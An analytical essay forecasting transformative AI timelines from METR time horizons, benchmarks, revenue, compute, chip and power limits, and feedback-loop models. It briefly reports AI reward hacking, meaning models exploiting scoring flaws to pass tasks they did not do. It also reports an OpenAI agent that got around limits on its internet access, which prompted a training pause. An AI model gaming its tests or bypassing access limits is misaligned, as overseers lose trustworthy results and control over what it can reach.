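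On the other hand, the 80% time horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one. If that continues, requiring greater reliability delays the date but doesn't rule it out. Small gains in reliability can also make a large practical difference. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an AI books a hotel in 20 steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the booking 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the booking 82% of the time.

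### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's researchers listed several ways their tasks differ from ordinary work, and Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes these differences central to its case against the measure. A program must be able to score every task, so few are open-ended. None involves working with other agents, few limit resources, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its researchers' peers. But if those people were consistently too slow or too fast, the projected dates would shift by a fixed amount and the growth rate would stay the same.

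Automatic scoring can also inflate the results. An AI can get full marks without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR counts the cases it detects as failures, but it may miss some. A solution that doesn't cheat can also pass the tests and still be unusable. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the share of false successes stays constant, the measured time horizon is too long but its growth rate is about right. The growth rate is also too high if models get better at cheating as they get better at coding.

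Naam has the most direct evidence about real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI completes research tasks inside the companies. He calculates from those figures that the 80% time horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Much of this gap may arise because the people METR timed had never seen the code before. Wiblin suggests that someone who worked on it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time, and Naam acknowledges that METR expected a difference of up to tenfold for this reason. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- or fourfold, or about two doublings.

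He also argues that performance on real work is growing far more slowly than the forecasts assume. Whether that is true depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two results, with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. But at 80% success, the same curves show hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

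So OpenAI's agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Two ranges are weak evidence for that, and the 80% figures come from extending the curves to tasks shorter than either range. But the difference greatly affects a forecast. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, reaching a month of work takes 9.3 doublings, which would happen by late 2029 if each doubling takes four months and by early 2032 if each takes seven. At the much slower rate the 80% figures suggest, it would take until about 2040.

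An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This supports Marcus's 2025 objection that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine.

Fithian's (2026) statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, partly answers him. Across 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1. Progress sped up afterwards, even though a growth rate that includes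 those models could have been too high for what followed. The time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months.

Tests further from software give mixed results. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified office tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were AI systems too. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine, the best results rose in a year from about $1,000 to $10,000, but its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. AA-Briefcase is closer to the month of work in the extrapolation, since it sets a month's worth of messy work in areas such as product management. Wiblin reports that the leading model, Claude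 Fable 5, met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

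AI could be well behind on messy work and still catch up soon, if it is improving there as fast as elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be improving that fast, because METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite. But even those tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. Wiblin thinks no existing test can show whether the gap between clean and messy work is narrowing, because the two kinds of work are too different to score on one scale. Until there is such a test, the dates in the table apply best to work that someone can specify fully in advance and check quickly. For AI that can replace whole jobs, the dates are closer to the earliest it could arrive.

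### The level needed and the shape of the curve

Even if the trend continues and AI can do a year's work at 80% success, it is unclear whether that would be enough to automate coding. The AI Futures Project once based its forecasts on the time horizon alone, but now doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to the "automated coder" it forecasts. An employee of five years knows why the company's software is built as it is and whom to ask when it breaks, which a new hire on a one-year project might never learn.

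One reply is that long projects consist largely of shorter ones. An AI that can plan a month of work, carry it out and notice its own mistakes may already have most of the skills it needs for a year of work. If so, later doublings should come faster than earlier ones, which would make the trend superexponential. A more abstract argument for this is that an AI that matched people at everything would succeed as often as they do at tasks of any length, so its time horizon, measured against people, would be infinite. A measure that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up before AI reached that point.

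The bend could make a large difference. The table below starts from 3.1 hours in May 2026, with a first doubling of four months.

| Each doubling takes | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| The same time | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | autumn 2028 | early 2031 |

In the first case the doublings get shorter so quickly that the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in the autumn of 2029. The infinity comes from the formula and isn't a prediction, but it helps explain why forecasters who agree on all the data so far can disagree by years. The AI Futures Project cites this sensitivity to the choice of curve as a reason for giving the time horizon less weight. The measurements can't show which of the three curves is right, because an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 fits them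 all.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary benchmarks are worse for long extrapolations because their scores stop at 100%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI can approach that limit. Late in 2024, OpenAI's o1 could solve almost none of the problems. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4, designed to remain too hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra saturated it in September 2026, just over a year after Tier 4 was released. Epoch has moved on to a collection of 50 unsolved research problems and, as of September, listed six as solved by AI, according to 80,000 Hours. These results are good evidence of rapid progress, but no score on a mathematics test corresponds to transformative AI.

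The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the limit at 100% by combining about 40 benchmarks into one score with no maximum. The AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 in August 2026, growing by 15 points a year. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double every four months and reach a month of work after about 29 more points, or two years. This agrees with the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from the same METR measurements. The index is more useful as a substitute when METR has no current figure. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's own version of it to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

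That version of the index is also METR's main evidence for faster progress at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considers most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

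### Revenue

Revenue is a useful check on all of these tests, because customers care whether AI is useful to them, not how it scores. 80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion. It grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026.

The organisation takes $10 trillion in revenue, a little under 10% of world output, as the level that would suggest something close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work. White-collar wages are about 25% of world output, and AI companies would probably collect much less than the full wage for any work they automated. Revenue of $1 trillion seems too low for such a system, and $100 trillion would nearly equal the whole world economy.

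Getting from $100 billion to $10 trillion requires a hundredfold increase:

- At threefold growth a year, it takes log(100) ÷ log(3) = 4.2 years, which ends in late 2030.
- At 5.5-fold growth, it takes log(100) ÷ log(5.5) = 2.7 years, which ends in mid-2029.

An error in the target would change the date only modestly. If the right level were $30 trillion, the date would move back by one year at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one.

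Extrapolating very short revenue trends produces absurd results. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue had kept growing at its pace in the first half of 2026, it would have equalled the output of the whole world in early 2028. The AI Futures Project expected growth to slow. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year for several years, but the group's median estimate of the leading company's growth rate was five- to sevenfold.

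Revenue can also rise for reasons other than better AI. Companies can devote more of their chips to serving customers and fewer to research, or charge more for the same computing power. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. For each dollar it spent on serving customers, its revenue went from about $1.60 to more than $3.30. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its revenue that year without spending any more on computing. It can't repeat that for long, since a margin can't exceed 100%. Revenue growth also depends on investment, which pays for the data centres AI companies need to serve more customers. If investors lost confidence, revenue growth could slow even while the models were still improving.

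Higher margins don't show that the growth is illusory, though, since customers accepted the prices. Demand for computing was so strong that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December and July, even though much better chips were available. Wiblin takes this as a sign that AI's usefulness was growing even faster than the supply of chips.

A harder problem is that the first $100 billion of revenue may be a poor guide to the next $9.9 trillion. AI companies have sold most successfully to programmers, whose work is easy to check. To keep growing at this rate, they will need customers in messier occupations, where AI does worse. 80,000 Hours accepts that if AI stays poor at such work, revenue will stop growing once AI has automated the easily verified tasks. Revenue should give an early indication of whether growth is continuing at this rate. By the end of September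 2027, threefold growth would bring it to about $300 billion and 5.5-fold growth to $550 billion.

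## Whether the inputs to AI progress can keep growing to 2030

The trends in capability and revenue depend on the computation AI companies use to train their models, the research that finds algorithms to make better use of it, and the money that pays for both. Companies have been increasing all three far faster than the world economy grows, which they can't do for long. If progress follows these inputs, AI is most likely to reach a given milestone while the inputs are growing fastest, probably before the early 2030s.

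80,000 Hours estimates that the computation used to train a leading model has grown more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third each year. Together, these give twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. By about 2028, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a few paragraphs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts peak growth at twofold a year for mobile phone adoption and 1.5-fold for solar power, both slower than the growth in training computation.

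### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and the institute's other data pages.

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5-fold since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | Epoch AI |
| The world's total AI computing power | 3.3-fold since 2022 | Epoch AI |
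| New AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024, down from 6-fold in 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Machine learning papers | 1.4-fold | 80,000 Hours |

Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because the leading companies have taken a larger share of the chips and put more of them into training. Neither share can exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power starts at 20% of the world total and grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold a year, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production.

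### Money

Companies can still afford the training runs themselves. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has projected about $10 billion for a model of the size 80,000 Hours expects to be possible in 2028. Frontier AI companies already take in ten times that much in a year. Before the final run, though, companies also spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, as Epoch AI's Denain and Wu point out.

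Total spending is nearer its limits. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending quadrupled every year for three more years, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion. The whole industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have no more share to gain, You calculates, quadrupling their computing power each year would require the industry's spending to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030.

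The companies that build most of the data centres can't pay for that out of current income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow within months. They could borrow, or AI revenue could grow to cover the cost. 80,000 Hours thinks AI revenue could reach trillions within one to three years on current trends, which would make an investment comparable to the building of the railways affordable.

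Growth may slow before the money runs out, because investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Larger expansions also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI would then have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035, rather than 2030 as the trend implied. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2-fold a year. The company's spending has since grown about threefold a year, so longer waits had not yet slowed OpenAI by late 2026.

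### Chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it could make more of them by making fewer phone chips on the same lines, but it has little capacity left to switch. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027. Switching the remaining 14% to AI would increase AI chip output by only about a sixth, and further growth would need new factories.

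TSMC is building more chip factories. It plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026 and has about 25 construction projects under way, according to a report on its October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). One is an extra 3-nanometre factory that should start mass production in the first half of 2028. But each factory needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, EUV machines.

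In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, worked out how much AI computing these machines could support. Data centres are measured by the electrical power they draw, and a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips requires about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine can make 75 passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips therefore occupies about three and a half machines for a year.

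He expected the world to have about 700 of the machines by the end of the decade. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth a year. He also put the cost of a gigawatt data centre at $50 billion, so the industry's $1 trillion of spending in 2026 would pay for roughly 20 gigawatts. The 200-gigawatt ceiling is about ten times that rate of building. If the industry's yearly additions kept doubling every year, they would reach the ceiling in a little over three years, or sooner if some of the machines kept making chips for phones and computers.

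The ceiling can rise, but only slowly. Dylan Patel expected ASML's output to grow from about 70 machines a year to just over 100 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives sales of 17 machines in the third quarter of 2026, which fits his starting figure. ASML has since said it will raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). If that applies to EUV machines, output would reach about 118 in 2028. Holding it there until 2030 would bring the world's total to about 790 machines instead of 700 and raise the ceiling from 200 gigawatts to about 225. ASML can also add capacity by upgrading machines customers already own, but it doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and the first phase of its new site won't be complete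 until 2029.

80,000 Hours thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might enable chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If the chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with the three- to fivefold growth of recent years. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. The largest sites each draw about one gigawatt. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need nine gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors, and cost $200 billion.

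80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%. The United States would have to build many power stations within a few years, and permits or a shortage of skilled workers could delay construction.

Still, power looks easier to obtain than chips. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. They also don't need all of it in one place. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* divides AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and serving customers, and companies can easily serve customers from many sites. Dylan Patel points out that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. A power shortage could delay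 particular projects, but it is less likely than lithography to limit the whole industry's growth.

### Data and researchers

In 2024 many people expected AI companies to run out of text to train on. Reinforcement learning has largely removed that limit for subjects with checkable answers. A company can give its model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The new model can then solve harder problems and produce more training data.

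The limit remains for work that nobody can check quickly. If a model proposes a business strategy, it may take years to see whether the strategy was good. Companies can use another AI to judge it, since judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, but that judgement is less reliable than a mathematical check. If AI can learn such work only by doing it in real firms, companies will have to deploy it widely and wait for results, and extra chips won't shorten the wait much.

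The supply of researchers is harder to measure. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate, it would have around 30,000 by 2029 and 300,000 a few years later. Not all employees do research, and other companies could grow even if OpenAI didn't, but the field would eventually run short of talented people. It needs more researchers over time because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. 80,000 Hours thinks the workforce can grow easily until the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

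### The window from 2028 to 2032

80,000 Hours concludes from these limits that AI will either become able to sustain its own progress by roughly 2028 to 2032 or begin to improve more slowly. AI could sustain its progress by earning enough to pay for the next round of chips, by contributing to research, or both. Otherwise, the slowdowns in chips and research would compound each other, because researchers with fewer new chips can run fewer experiments. Progress that used to take two years might then take five to seven.

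Epoch AI has been somewhat more optimistic about the years before 2030. In its 2024 study, it concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If training runs grew fourfold a year from there, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also finds that investment, chips, data and energy could all keep growing on trend until the end of the decade. Someone would still have to pay for that growth, which is why Epoch AI's later work on spending and lead times points to an earlier slowdown. The AI Futures Project also expects growth to slow gradually. These forecasters disagree mostly about 2028 to 2030, as few of them expect present growth rates to last well into the 2030s.

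Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, and a 4% chance in each later year, provided it hasn't already arrived. The drop is in line with 80,000 Hours' estimate, since a 10% yearly chance would become about 4% if two years of progress came to take five.

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
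| 2028 | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| 2029 | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| 2030 | 7.3% | 34.4% |
| 2031 | 2.6% | 37.0% |
| 2032 | 2.5% | 39.5% |
| 2037 | 2.1% | 50.7% |

The four most likely years for the milestone to arrive are all before 2031, but it has only a 34% chance of arriving by then, and the median is 2037. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the median moves to 2047, assuming a 4% chance each year from then on.

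The limits on inputs explain why the yearly chance in this forecast falls after 2030, but not why it starts at 10%. Someone who accepts the same argument about inputs could start with a yearly chance of 3% and cut it to 1.2% after 2030, which gives the milestone only an 11% chance by the end of 2030. To choose between 3% and 10%, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how close current systems are to the milestone. 80,000 Hours puts 40% on arrival in the next few years, 30% on a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30% on everything else. It says these figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, though it considers putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% clearly overconfident.

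### Could progress outlast the inputs?

New methods have replaced old ones before. Reinforcement learning took over in 2024, just as returns from larger models seemed to be falling. 80,000 Hours counts a new source of improvement every year or two and a fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. But researchers usually use a lot of computing power to find and test such methods, so a shortage of chips would probably make discoveries rarer as well.

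How much the yearly chance of arrival falls after 2030 matters more for forecasts about the 2030s than for forecasts about 2030. Suppose half of the 10% yearly chance comes from discoveries that don't depend on growing inputs. After 2030, that half would stay at 5%, while the other half would fall from 5% to 2%. The yearly chance would then be 7% instead of 4%, and the median arrival date would be 2034 instead of 2037. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would still be 34%.

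Very large revenue could also loosen the limits. Making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre takes three and a half lithography machines, which cost about $1.2 billion. The data centre costs $50 billion, so AI companies could pay several times as much for the machines without greatly raising their total costs. But ASML, which makes the machines, would need time to produce more. Its suppliers have lived through earlier booms and busts and are wary of expanding. At one of them, the optics company Zeiss, fewer than a thousand highly specialised people do this work, by Dylan Patel's estimate. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion in 2028, most of the extra machines it paid for would arrive in the 2030s, which would make the later slowdown milder but do little to change a forecast for 2030.

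AI progress also need not slow as soon as growth in chip production does. If the world's AI computing power has just tripled in a year, two-thirds of it is new. If companies then bought that same amount every year, the total would still rise by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. Better software can also get more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. You therefore sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, even if growth in chips slows sharply.

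### Pauses and regulation

People can also slow AI on purpose, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models more broadly after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

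These pauses affected training and releases, not chip purchases. Epoch AI's November figures show little sign of a slowdown in the industry's inputs. Anthropic's spending on computing was still rising fourfold a year in the third quarter, and the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by their supplier, Broadcom, doubled from the second quarter to the third. A company that stops training for two months while new chips keep arriving can make up some of the lost time afterwards, and its rivals may not have stopped at all. A short pause by one company should therefore change a forecast for 2030 very little.

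A coordinated slowdown would matter far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The AI Futures Project had published tentative proposals for American regulation a month earlier. Such proposals alone are only weak evidence that a slowdown will happen. It would be stronger evidence if governments agreed on limits they could verify, or if several companies stopped together and did not restart while a competitor caught up.

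OpenAI's pauses followed dangerous behaviour by very capable agents. Such incidents make a slowdown more likely, but they are also evidence that AI is close to important milestones. A forecaster who counts only the delay will therefore predict dates that are too late.

### War and financial crisis

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of leading AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion before 2030 a 25% chance. Companies could continue for a while with their existing chips, and 80,000 Hours thinks new American factories could restore some supply within a couple of years. TSMC already has factories in Arizona and has brought forward mass production at the second to the third quarter of 2027. A war might also lead governments to spend enormous sums on AI for military advantage, though few new chips would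 be available at first.

A financial crash could leave the factories without customers. Even without a crash, You warns, capital spending is not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly after 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks a severe recession could delay larger training runs by several years. Chips already bought would remain in use, perhaps at much lower prices, so research could continue on a smaller budget.

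The table applies each event to the worked example, assuming that it begins in January 2028. The yearly chances are illustrative guesses.

| Event | Assumed yearly chance of the milestone | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% throughout | 34% |
| One leading company pauses for two months | 9% in 2028, then 10% | just under 34% |
| All leading companies stop for a year | 0% in 2028, then 10% | 27% |
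| Financial crash | 5% from 2028 to 2030 | 23% |
| War over Taiwan | 4% from 2028 to 2030 | 20% |
| Lasting international halt | 1% from 2028 to 2030 | 13% |

Timing makes a large difference. A war that began in late 2030 would hardly change the chance of arrival by the end of that year, though it could move the median by several years. A forecaster also has to weight each event by its probability. If the crash has a 15% chance, the war and the lasting halt have 10% each, and no two of them happen together, the overall chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 34% to 29%. If a forecaster's yearly chances already allow for such events, subtracting them again would count them twice.

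## Models of AI that speeds up its own development

Chips and researchers may become scarce after 2030, but by then AI could be doing much of the research itself. This might speed up progress so much that the dates from simple extrapolation are too late. Models of this feedback loop produce some of the earliest forecasts. These forecasts depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up work inside the companies that build it, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

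### How the loop works

Researchers improve AI largely by trial and error. They think of a change to the training method, write code to test it, run the test on their company's chips and use the result to decide what to try next. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, AI takes over this work in three stages.

The AI automates coding first, but that alone has a limited effect. If coding takes up 40% of a project and everything else takes as long as before, instant coding makes the project only 1.7 times as fast.

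AI then takes over the choice of experiments. Researchers call skill at this "research taste", and a company with better taste learns more from the same chips. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Eli Lifland estimated that the best researchers' taste is worth four times as much as a median researcher's. He had raised the figure slightly because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers.

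In the last stage AI does both jobs, and each model helps to produce a better one sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the current generation took 12 months to develop. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the next generation also takes 12 months. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the wait falls by a quarter each time, to 9 months and then just under 7. In theory, infinitely many generations would arrive within 48 months, counting the 12 spent on the current one. But if each improvement needs two and a half times as much research as the last, the waits lengthen to 15 months and then 19, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

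AI can make research much faster without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI doubles a company's rate of progress and the rate then stays constant, the company has gained a lot, but the feedback loop isn't sustaining itself.

### A date from three numbers

The December 2025 model used METR's time horizon to set how capable an automated coder must be. In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies). It gave uplift the most weight and published a simple version of the method that needs only three numbers.

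Tools that make no difference have an uplift of 1, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026 and 20x for the automated coder, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The table varies one of these estimates at a time.

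| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | spring 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | late 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | autumn 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | autumn 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | spring 2030 |

The date depends most on today's uplift, which ought to be the easiest number to know. A METR study of developers gave 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, while responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4x. Kokotajlo's figure of 2x is a compromise that also takes into account a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of 1.7x for all AI research labour.

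The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for that, the AI Futures Project gets a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

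If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. But some of the apparent growth could come from differences between the two surveys. The 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey.

The 20x figure is a judgement about the speed-up at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. The full model gives 32x, but Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can complete coding tasks even if it is less efficient at them than people. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update doubted that any speed-up shows that AI can replace programmers, since a programmer who works 20 times as fast is still planning the software and telling the AI what to build. One reply was that AI will take over a growing share of the work until programmers have none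 left, so the speed-up is a fair indicator of how close that point is. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and the average speed-up would be a poor indicator of how hard they are.

In the full model, the doubling time can also shorten as AI automates more coding tasks, and chips and staff can change. Estimates based on time horizon, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the inputs. The group acknowledged that it might have favoured inputs that fitted its existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift estimates.

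### How the group's dates moved

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | December 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes to a harder one halfway down the table. By the group's definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. So between April and November, the dates moved earlier by more than the table shows.

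In December 2025 the new model gave later dates than its predecessor, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. The Japanese technology journalist 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported the model's headline dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributed the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, but the group gave these less weight than its lower estimate of the speed-up.

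The April revision reversed part of that delay. The AI Futures Project cited the faster time-horizon trend and the popularity of coding agents. Claude Code, for example, had reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation in private as well as in public.

The group's dates changed little in August. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that obstacles would make the step from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

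These forecasts are less precise than they look. Another reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028, a month before his median for the superhuman AI researcher, even though an AI that matches top experts at everything should also be able to do AI research.

### Trials, surveys and task counts

The most careful measurements of uplift come from outside the AI companies, and they are much lower than the companies' own. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study, the source of Kokotajlo's lower bound, found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought those figures were too low because developers who expected AI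 to help were less willing to take part.

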